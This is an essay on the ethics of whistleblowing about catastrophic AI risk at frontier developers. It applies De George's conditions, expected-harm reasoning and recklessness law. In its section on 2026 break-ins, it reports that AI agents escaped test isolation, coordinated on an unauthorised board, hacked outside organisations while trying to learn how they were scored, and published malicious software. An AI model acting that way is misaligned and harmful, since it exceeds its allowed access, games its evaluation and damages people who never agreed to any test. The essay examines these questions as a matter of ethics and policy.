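# The ethics of whistleblowing about AI risk

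## What whistleblowing is and the classic conditions for it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation by someone who learned of it through their position there. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) still called the word new, and described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work, about neglect or abuse that threatens the public interest. Philosophers and business ethicists have since set out conditions under which an employee may blow the whistle, and stricter ones under which an employee must. They mostly had dangerous products, fraud and, later, state secrets in mind.

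The ethics of whistleblowing about AI risk applies the general ethics of whistleblowing to people inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these people believe that their employer is taking a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, many billions of dollars in damage, or even human extinction. Colleagues with the same information may think the fear is overblown. An insider (a current or former employee, contractor or board member with privileged knowledge of the company) who believes the risk is real has to decide what to do about it, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement.

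### The parts of the act

Peter Jubb's *Whistleblowing* (1999) offers an unusually exact definition with six necessary elements: act, actor, subject, target, recipient and outcome. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas 2015) explains each element, and a hypothetical case can illustrate them. An engineer at a frontier AI developer tests a new model and finds that it gives useful help with making a biological weapon. Managers decide to release the model anyway and leave the finding out of the published safety report. The engineer sends the test results to a legislator, who reads them out at a hearing.

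The act is the intentional release of information, so accidentally leaving a laptop on a train does not count. The actor is someone who has or had privileged access to the organisation's information. The subject is wrongdoing that the organisation deliberately conceals, which here means the finding and the decision to hide it. The target is the organisation itself. The recipient is an outside body that could correct the wrongdoing, and the outcome is that the information enters the public domain.

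Jubb calls his definition restrictive, and other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, counts reports made inside the organisation as well as reports to supervisory authorities and the media, though he thinks reports to the media raise the most ethical questions. The textbook definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* also includes internal recipients, provided that the employee had no authority to contact them. Delmas allows even complete outsiders, such as investigative journalists, to count as whistleblowers. Jubb's outcome element looks too strict here. An insider who reports to a regulator that then acts without publishing anything has faced nearly the same moral choice as the engineer above. Both cases fall under the broader term "disclosure", which means revealing confidential facts to someone the company has not authorised to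 receive them.

Leaking for gain is one of several acts that resemble whistleblowing. An engineer who sells a training method to a competitor discloses a secret on purpose, but the secret does not concern wrongdoing and the buyer does not plan to remedy any. Those differences are enough to tell the cases apart, so Jubb can leave motive out of his definition, which seems right. Delmas counts Bradley Birkenfeld, a wealth manager who exposed fraud at a Swiss bank, as a whistleblower although the US government awarded him $104 million. Motive may still matter to whether a disclosure was justified. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, suggest that a disclosure is justified at first sight when the whistleblower expects to suffer more from it than to gain. They admit that this test is little help in judging a vengeful leak that brings criminals to justice.

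Policy dissent is open disagreement with what an organisation has chosen to do. An employee who signs a petition against a military contract that the company itself announced is a dissenter. The employee discloses nothing, because the contract is already public.

A public warning about AI risk states a judgement about danger without revealing confidential facts. An insider who resigns and says in an interview that the company is moving too fast has given a public warning, while an engineer who hands over confidential test results has made a disclosure. A warning doesn't break a promise of secrecy, though it may break a non-disparagement agreement, which bars criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. A warning also gives the audience very little to check. Listeners take it seriously mainly because they assume the speaker has seen something alarming, and a speaker can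 rely on that assumption. Some warnings hint at confidential facts, as in "I left because of what the tests showed", and a warning that reveals enough of them becomes a disclosure.

### Why it seems to need a justification

Most writers on whistleblowing start by assuming that it needs a moral defense, though it is not obvious that telling the public about a danger should need one. According to Boot, the usual view is that whistleblowing is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh.

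Bok traces the problem to three elements of whistleblowing, each of which gives a different reason for caution: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. Whistleblowers dissent by setting their own judgement against that of colleagues and superiors, who may know more than they do. They breach loyalty by raising the alarm as members of the team who were trusted with the facts. They also accuse identifiable people of neglect or abuse, and a mistaken accusation wrongs those people even if it is later withdrawn. Jubb similarly describes whistleblowing as a dissenting act of public accusation that necessarily involves disloyalty, and he states the dilemma in terms of confidentiality and the organisation's rights over its own information.

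Kumar and Santoro report a common argument for the loyalty element, which is that employees agree to an organisation's rules when they take the job and also owe something beyond the contract to fellow workers, who might not approve of the disclosure. The philosopher Ronald Duska, as summarised by Oxford University Press, denies that a company is the kind of thing to which anyone can owe loyalty. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* considers the breach of loyalty alongside the natural duty not to harm others, which an employee may violate by keeping quiet about a service that injures the public.

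Bok's elements also show why a public warning is easier to defend than a disclosure. A warning breaches no confidence, so it avoids much of the charge of disloyalty. It still needs some defence, because the speaker dissents and usually accuses.

### De George's five conditions

The best-known account of when a disclosure is justified comes from a 1981 essay by the business ethicist Richard De George about engineers in large corporations. His example was the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The book chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* describes crash tests on cars with the tank moved from above the rear axle to the rear. When one car backed into a wall at 17.8 miles per hour, the welds on the tank split, the filler pipe pulled out and the tank fell off. In two other tests, a moving barrier struck a car at 21 miles per hour, and fuel leaked again.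 The engineers responsible for the Pinto's components still signed their approval, and the test results went to a product meeting of senior managers. The chapter also recounts that Ford defended the fuel system for months before recalling 1.5 million Pintos in 1978.

De George asked what engineers in that position owe the public. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his answer. As a rule of thumb, De George thought, engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public with information about the safety of a product if:

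1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels available inside the corporation, including the board of directors.

Meeting these conditions makes disclosure permissible. For it to be obligatory, De George added two more:

4. the engineer must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy wrong; and
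5. there must be strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George says that workers may go public *if* they meet the first three conditions, which makes those conditions sufficient for permission. He does not say that anyone who fails one of them acts wrongly. His rule of thumb therefore does not cover an employee who never reached the board, perhaps because the board refused to meet. He uses stronger language for obligation, where the extra conditions *have to be* fulfilled. Teachers of the subject, however, often treat every condition on the list as a requirement. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, concludes that engineers should try to resolve the matter inside the organisation before they are allowed to make it public.

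De George requires documented evidence only for an obligation to blow the whistle. Read literally, his conditions permit an employee with a serious concern to go public without any documents, after working through the company's internal channels. Kumar and Santoro are stricter and would rule out any disclosure without adequate evidence. De George also does not mention the harm that a disclosure might itself do. That omission hardly matters when the disclosure is about a car's fuel tank. Delmas, writing about classified government information, requires serious precautions against such harm. She also excuses the whistleblower from trying lawful routes first where these would be useless.

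Later versions soften De George's wording. The TU Delft page credits him with a list that differs from his at several points:

| Condition | De George, as Lee quotes him | TU Delft's version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A product will do serious and considerable harm | A product or policy will do such harm, to users, bystanders or the public at large |
| Internal channels | Exhausted, including the board | Exhausted, or used as far as the danger to others and to the employee makes reasonable |
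| Evidence | The employee has documented evidence | The employee has evidence or can get access to it |
| Prevention | Strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm | Good reason to believe that it will probably do so, at reasonable cost |

These changes matter for AI because an insider who fears an imminent release can satisfy the softer requirement on internal channels without waiting months for a board meeting. Someone facing an uncertain danger may also be able to meet the standard of "probably". But the TU Delft page presents all five conditions together as a test of whether whistleblowing is "justified and even morally required", and so loses De George's distinction between what an employee may do and what an employee must do.

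### Permission, duty and going beyond duty

If disclosure is merely permissible, an insider does no wrong by speaking or by staying silent, but if it is a duty, staying silent is wrong. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is morally good but goes beyond duty, as when a passer-by runs into a burning house to save a stranger.

Boot explains why many people consider whistleblowing supererogatory. Employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison, so it seems harsh to say that morality demands such a sacrifice. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2018) argue that whistleblowing, understood as an individual act of dissent, can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. De George's scheme also allows for this view. An insider who has exhausted the internal channels but lacks documents or doubts that publicity will help is permitted, but not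 obliged, to speak. Speaking anyway, at great personal sacrifice and for the public's sake, can fairly be called supererogatory.

De George justifies disclosure by the harm it prevents. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory does not fit the facts about real whistleblowers. He instead bases their obligation on complicity, the moral responsibility for a wrong that one helps others commit.

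### What insiders at frontier developers can see

All of this assumes that the insider knows something outsiders do not. At a frontier developer, the gap can be wide. Before a release, staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, breaking into computer systems or deceiving the people who supervise it. Outsiders usually get a summary. Insiders may know which tests the team dropped for lack of time, whether the company shipped the version that passed, and how hard the testers tried. A model that fails a dangerous task when testers ask once may succeed after a week of better instructions and tools, so a reassuring result means little to a reader who does not know how much effort went into it.

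Developers also use models internally before releasing them, to write code or help with research, and outsiders may not know that a given model exists. If it does something alarming on the company's own systems, employees may be the only witnesses. Security is just as hard to observe from outside. A model runs on its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Staff can know how many people have access to the weights and whether anyone has tried to steal them.

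An insider may also be able to document how decisions were made, including who objected to a release, what answer they got, and whether managers moved a safety threshold after seeing the results. The insider may still misjudge those decisions, since one team can find a fault without hearing that another team has fixed it. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues similarly that people who leak state secrets rarely know the constraints that decision makers faced or all the consequences of a leak. Kumar and Santoro answer that every choice under uncertainty has this defect, and that Sagar's standard would rule out all disclosure. Their answer is persuasive, but it does not help an individual engineer find out whether the fault is still there.

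### Where AI risk strains the conditions

De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do. That word was reasonable for the Pinto, because with enough cars on the road, some will be hit from behind at 21 miles per hour. A catastrophe from AI is at most probable, and perhaps not even that. It might happen once or never, and there are no past cases from which to work out a rate. An insider who puts the chance at five per cent is making a very serious claim, but is also saying that the harm will most likely not occur.

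Experts also disagree about whether the danger is real. A reasonable, impartial observer could see the problem with a split fuel tank, but two such observers can read the same test of an AI model and reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree less about the result than about what later, more capable systems will do. Documents can prove that managers ignored a warning without showing whether it was correct.

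The company has often broken no law. Fraud and illegal dumping violate rules that an authority is responsible for enforcing. An insider who fears a lawful training run has to argue that it is wrong on other grounds, most likely that it is reckless, meaning that the company knowingly takes a substantial risk of harm to others without adequate justification. Even an official who agrees may lack the power to intervene.

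Recalling the Pinto dealt with the danger because no other manufacturer was going to start building it. But if a disclosure stops one frontier AI developer, a competitor may train a similar model a few months later, so the insider will struggle to find strong evidence that going public would prevent the catastrophe. On De George's scheme, this counts against a duty to disclose, but it doesn't affect the permission to disclose, which doesn't depend on success.

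## How serious must a harm be when it is only probable?

Insiders at frontier developers can almost never say that a catastrophe *will* happen, so they can meet De George's first condition only if "will" can mean less than certainty. The condition could plausibly require that the harm be nearly certain, that it be more likely than not, or that its size be great enough when weighted by its probability, in which case a small chance of an enormous harm also counts as serious.

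### Three readings of "will"

Requiring near-certain harm is too strict, though it suits the Pinto case, where some fires were bound to happen, and protects colleagues from public accusations about imagined dangers. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, tried to warn in 1986 that launching Challenger was too risky. Earlier shuttles had come back safely, so he could not have known that this one would be lost. Babić (2021), in *Obedience and Disobedience in the Context of Whistleblowing*, still treats him as a whistleblower. Babić requires only "some real risk" and does not say how large it must be.

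The Ethics Centre's wording of De George's evidence condition, which requires the employee to have proof of "a serious and likely danger", comes close to the more-likely-than-not reading. Civil courts use a similar standard to settle what happened in the past, but it works badly for future harms because it ignores their size. A 40 per cent chance of killing a thousand people would fail the test, while a 60 per cent chance of injuring ten would pass. The result also depends on the period chosen. A danger with a ten per cent chance of striking each year will probably not strike this year, but will more likely than not strike within seven years.

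Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a danger counts for less as it becomes less likely but is never excluded merely for being improbable. Kumar and Santoro's definition of whistleblowing fits this approach, since it covers "immediate or even potential danger to the public interest".

One could also keep the word "will" and argue that a company that releases a dangerous model *will* expose people to a risk, and that perhaps this exposure already harms them. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never materialises harms anyone. Even if it does, distinguishing trivial exposures from grave ones still requires considering expected harm, that is, how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be.

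### The harm that the conduct adds

An insider discloses something in particular that a company has done or plans to do. The relevant harm is therefore the part that this conduct is responsible for:

*expected harm of the conduct = (probability of the harm with the conduct − probability without it) × size of the harm*

Consider again the engineer whose employer releases a model that helps with biological weapons and hides the test result. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 3 in 10,000 with the release and 2 in 10,000 without it. The release then adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths.

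The release will most likely cause no deaths, and the figure of 100 expected deaths is an average over many decisions of the same kind. It still allows a rough comparison with older cases. Babić puts the deaths from the Pinto's flaw at up to 180. If a toll of that order was serious enough for De George, 100 expected deaths is at least in the same range, unless the certainty of a harm matters morally in its own right.

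The total risk from AI can mislead an insider, because it is different from the risk that a particular act of misconduct adds. One insider might think that AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity, and know that her company published a routine safety report two weeks late. Her colleague might put the total at one per cent, but know that managers switched off the monitoring on a powerful model, which he thinks adds a tenth of a percentage point. The late report adds almost nothing to the risk, even if the total is 50 per cent. By the colleague's estimate, the missing monitoring adds 0.001 × 8 billion, or eight million expected deaths. He has by far the stronger case for disclosure, although he is much less worried about AI in general. Her general worry is better suited to a public warning than to a disclosure about the late report.

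The subtraction in the formula depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, the company can say that its own release adds very little. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons why AI companies press on, and insists that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it. The argument also has an arithmetical problem. If five companies each do enough to cause a disaster, each can truthfully claim to add nothing, even though together they cause all of it. It then makes more sense to ask what they add jointly.

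The risk that a disclosure can remove also differs from the risk that the conduct adds. If the engineer has a one in five chance of getting the release stopped, the disclosure saves 20 of the 100 expected lives. The textbook chapter *Whistleblowing* describes a "harm-preventing view", on which a disclosure is justified if it starts a causal process that prevents serious harm. Taken literally, this view means that an insider can't know whether speaking was right until the outcome is known. A test based on probability is more usable. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a hypothetical US government programme to build AI that matches humans at every cognitive task. She suggests that the law should protect staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. This is easier to show than the "substantial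 and specific danger" in an existing statute.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Hastings-Woodhouse's wording sets no minimum for the reduction in probability, and neither does the formula. One objection is that even a tiny risk could then seem to justify a leak. Häggström calculates that a product with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people kills 8,000 on average. He also cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If they count too, the same risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths. If an employee sees a one in ten billion chance that a trivial software change leads to extinction, that is less than one expected death among people alive today. With Bostrom's future people included, it is a million, and the employee seems to have a case for leaking the company's code.

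Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any probability, however small, of a sufficiently large outcome outweighs any ordinary good. The best-known illustration is "Pascal's mugging", named after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to wager on God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something far more valuable. You don't believe him, so he raises the promised reward until its value, multiplied by the tiny probability you assign to his keeping the promise, exceeds the value of what is in your wallet. An insider who has already decided to leak can rationalize the decision in the same way, by imagining worse and worse outcomes until the expected harm of staying silent outweighs the reasons against leaking.

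Häggström takes the objection seriously. He would give the 8,000 expected deaths great weight, but he declines to call the product impermissible on that calculation alone. He also leaves future generations out of his case against AI companies because he thinks a threat to everyone now alive is enough to support it.

The simplest answer is to ignore negligible probabilities. Everybody does this in practice, and Häggström says he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of a fatal crash. Deciding which probabilities are negligible is much harder. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at two per cent because he thought AI might help to avert other dangers to humanity.

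Any such threshold causes problems when a company applies it to one decision at a time. Häggström points out that if a two per cent risk were acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next model and for every rival's. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. A threshold therefore has to cover a whole course of conduct, which makes it hard for insiders to apply, since they often see only a single release. There is also a deeper theoretical problem. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory for ranking gambles is either fanatical, absurdly timid about small risks to large gains, or inconsistent in its rankings.

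A second reply is to demand a causal path. The engineer can explain how the release might lead to mass death and estimate the probability of each step, whereas the mugger cannot explain how he will produce the reward. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a group with murderous intent uses the model over the next few years, a one in a hundred chance that its help turns a failed plot into a working weapon, and a one in ten chance that the weapon kills a million people. Multiplying these gives the example's 1 in 10,000. The numbers are invented, but separating the steps lets a critic say which one is wrong. The employee with the trivial software change has no such path to offer, so it is just as easy to imagine that the change prevents extinction, or that leaking the code causes it.

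Even a detailed path can rest on guesses, so the estimate should also hold up when checked by experts who have no wish to see it confirmed. If each of the engineer's three numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the true chance might be anything from one in ten million to one in ten. Babić warns that an insider's facts may be true but only a fraction of what the decision requires. A biologist might know that the model's advice fails at a step the engineer has never heard of. How sure an insider must be after such checking is a matter of evidence, but an estimate that can't withstand an expert's first question should carry no weight, however severe the harm.

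The causal-path reply seems the most useful of these. It rules out Pascal's mugger without requiring an exact cut-off, and it suits insiders, who tend to know a lot about one step in the path. The fanaticism objection also has less force against worries about AI as a whole, because many researchers put the probability of harm at around ten per cent, which is too high to count as Pascalian. The objection applies mainly to claims about how much one company's decision adds to the risk, since that amount can be very small.

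### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

An expected-harm calculation gives the same result whether the people at risk chose the danger or never heard of it, but most people think this difference matters. In Häggström's main example, you are in a taxi with two close family members when it reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. You would of course refuse, because the jump has a one per cent risk of killing everyone in the car.

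Häggström, writing in August 2025, then compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5. The taxi passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The taxi holds four people, and the model might endanger eight billion. The driver also asks the passengers, which Altman does not do with the people his model might endanger. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger obligation to hold back than the driver.

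The comparison is weaker for the benefits. Five minutes is a trivial gain, whereas a capable AI model might speed up medical research or, as Aaronson hopes, reduce other threats to humanity. Häggström acknowledges the difference but thinks the possible loss far outweighs it. Much then depends on how large the risk is. He puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages, though he contends that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release anything.

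The fact that GPT-5 did not end the world does not show that the risk was acceptable, since most jumps over the bridge would not end in a crash either. Häggström makes a similar point about the first nuclear test. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their 1946 report judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", though the test had already taken place in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know this when they took the risk on everyone's behalf.

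Proper consent is hard to define on this scale. In medicine, patients can refuse a treatment. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent loses its meaning if individuals cannot opt out. But if each of eight billion people had a veto, no large technology would go ahead. Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. He thinks no country has come near this.

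Collective consent gives insiders a reason to speak apart from expected harm. Voters and legislators can't accept or reject a risk that a company has hidden from them. So the company that hides its weapons test wrongs the public even if most people, fully informed, would have accepted the release. This is a reason to disclose facts that bear on the danger, but not trade secrets that wouldn't change anyone's view of it.

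Contractualists judge risks differently. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each person objects on their own behalf, and small complaints from many people do not add up to a large one. Contractualists can apply this to risk by considering each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. In the hypothetical release, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over eight billion people, adds a 1 in 80 million chance of death for each of them. Hardly anyone could complain much about that, particularly if the model is useful to them.

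Many people will find this too lenient. It would also judge the Ford Pinto leniently, because each driver faced only a small extra danger. Some contractualists therefore compare the losses that people end up with, so that the victim's death counts in full against the other customers' convenience. That version is too strict, because it would rule out nearly every road and airline, since nearly all of them will eventually kill somebody.

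Extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so a decision that adds a one per cent chance of extinction adds a one per cent chance of death for each person, the same risk the taxi driver proposes. Even at Häggström's one in a million, each person bears 80 times the risk imposed by releasing the weapons-capable model. Contractualists can therefore object strongly to extinction risks without adding up lives, and without reasoning that would also justify giving in to Pascal's mugger. They still have to consider what each person stands to gain. A dying patient who hopes for an AI-designed cure might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would reject.

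### How far apart the experts are

Estimates of the total risk differ so widely that an insider cannot look up the right figure. The largest recent survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Of the researchers who answered its questions about extreme outcomes, 51 per cent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at ten per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Only a tenth of those invited responded. Staff at frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers to invite.

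Several people with inside knowledge gave much higher estimates in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing that the companies are "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a colleague's estimate. The essay *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies the colleague as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and lists his estimate with those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

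Other estimates are lower or concern lesser disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from individuals, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun at one extreme and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at the other. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study published in June 2026. In the study, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and revised their answers after seeing one another's reasoning.

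| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | Not stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
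| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | IDM |
| Earlier forecasting tournament | Extinction from AI | This century | Near 3% | IDM |
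| Yann LeCun, listed in 2025 | "Doom", variously defined | Not stated | Below 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, listed in 2025 | "Doom", variously defined | Not stated | 99.9% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These numbers measure different things. Williams assumes that nobody regulates or slows down, so his 70 per cent is compatible with a much lower overall estimate. The MIT panel's catastrophe could be a financial loss in which nobody dies. Some warnings come without a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano has given figures elsewhere, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46 per cent, but someone who reads only "meaningful risk" might take it to mean two per cent or thirty.

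The answers also depend on who is asked and how. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was five per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, asked a nearly identical question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. People who attend an evening about AI risk are not typical, and neither is an insider's circle of colleagues, whether they are worried or not. Wording has large effects even within one survey. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042, but did not expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098.

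According to IBTimes Australia, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC in September that a ten per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Both remarks seem fair, so an insider who quotes ten per cent is giving a reasonable opinion rather than a measurement.

The disagreement matters less for the ethics of disclosure than it first appears to. Even one in 10,000, the upper limit that *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives for LeCun's estimate, would amount to 800,000 expected deaths if the outcome were extinction. On the expected-harm reading, a sceptic could therefore grant that the total risk is serious. None of these people has estimated how much a particular decision by a particular company adds to it. The MIT study comes nearest, because its panel also considered what would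 happen if the world adopted cost-effective safeguards. Its estimates for every risk fell, though five stayed above ten per cent. The difference between the two sets of estimates is a rough guess at how much neglecting the safeguards adds, but for the whole world rather than one developer. An insider has to estimate the effect of a company's decision from knowledge of that company.

### The break-ins of 2026

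An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. Until July 2026, almost all evidence that such agents might escape control came from experiments. That month, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, reports that the attack happened during a test and that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

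METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, gave the fullest account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

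So moderate harm is now on record. The agents entered the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to be part of any test, and the developers' precautions failed. The incidents also make part of the causal path less speculative, because an insider who worries that agents could escape a test, work together and attack outside computers can point to a case in which they did all three.

The break-ins provide no evidence for the many further steps that extinction would require. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so hacking was close to what their developers had asked them to do. According to METR, they were looking for information about a score and did not try to seize power or hurt anyone. To cause human extinction, agents would need to pursue much more dangerous goals, persist against determined opposition, and have a way to kill billions of people.

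The break-ins should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to the extent that they were more likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. If they were twice as likely, someone who started at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to odds of 2 to 9, which is about 18 per cent. Someone who started at 0.01 per cent moves to about 0.02 per cent. The two still disagree almost as much as before. Someone who expected careless testing to cause such accidents whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe has no reason to change their estimate.

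An insider may not need to make the larger claim. If staff know that a test environment still has the fault that let agents escape, and managers plan to run the same tests again, another break-in may well be more likely than not. Whether that harm is serious enough depends on whose computers the agents are likely to reach. A website that hosts software can recover from a week of disruption, but patients may die if a hospital's computers are disrupted for that long.

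## Conduct that is reckless but lawful

A company that keeps running tests in an environment it knows to be faulty may endanger a hospital's computers without clearly breaking any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. One of their complaints was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

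An insider who discloses such a risk is still accusing the company of something, usually recklessness, and has to be able to say what it is.

### The parts of recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. So a company is reckless only if it is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification.

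A company is reckless if it knew of a danger and went ahead anyway, and negligent if it should have noticed the danger but didn't. In the example of the model that helps with biological weapons, the engineer's report and the managers' reply would show whether the company knew. Often, though, the testers know the result but the executive who approves the release has seen only a summary. Managers may also cancel a test because they fear what it will show. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

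The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows that they were aware of a general danger, but not that they knew of the danger in any particular release. A manager who sincerely reads a worrying test result as harmless is not reckless on this definition, even if that reading is badly mistaken.

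The Code sets no numerical threshold for a substantial risk. As with expected harm, a small probability can be enough if the harm is vast. Using a model internally can also create a substantial risk, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Justification is usually the hardest part to judge. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation he knows will probably kill the patient. He is not reckless, because the patient has no safer option. A developer can similarly argue that its model will speed up medical research, or that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

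Judge Learned Hand offered a rough way to test such arguments in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. He held that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. Where a precaution would remove only part of the risk, *P* should be the part it removes. Suppose that a three-week delay would allow the company to build a filter that prevents 90 of the 100 expected deaths from releasing the weapons-capable model. US regulators typically value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million, which makes the filter worth at least $900 million. If the delay costs the company and its customers $50 million, skipping it is a gross failure. At $800 million, reasonable people could argue about it.

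Hand's formula is a test of negligence, and recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. An insider can still use the formula to compare the burden of a safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. The benefits of AI may justify releasing a model, but they rarely justify omitting an easy safeguard that would leave those benefits almost intact.

Many American states make it a crime to recklessly put others in danger of death, so a reckless release may be illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose safety test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if a user prompts it in a way that gets past its restrictions. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test. Bullock and Arnold suggest that an enterprising prosecutor might be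 able to win a conviction after a disaster, but they consider it highly uncertain whether the release would be illegal before one. An employee deciding whether to report the company before any disaster therefore can't rely on the release being illegal.

### Published safety commitments

An insider who calls a release reckless is asking outsiders to trust her estimate of the risk. They don't need to trust it as much if she can show that the company promised not to release a model that failed a certain test, then released one that did. The company chose the standard itself, and legislators may have held back from regulating because of that promise.

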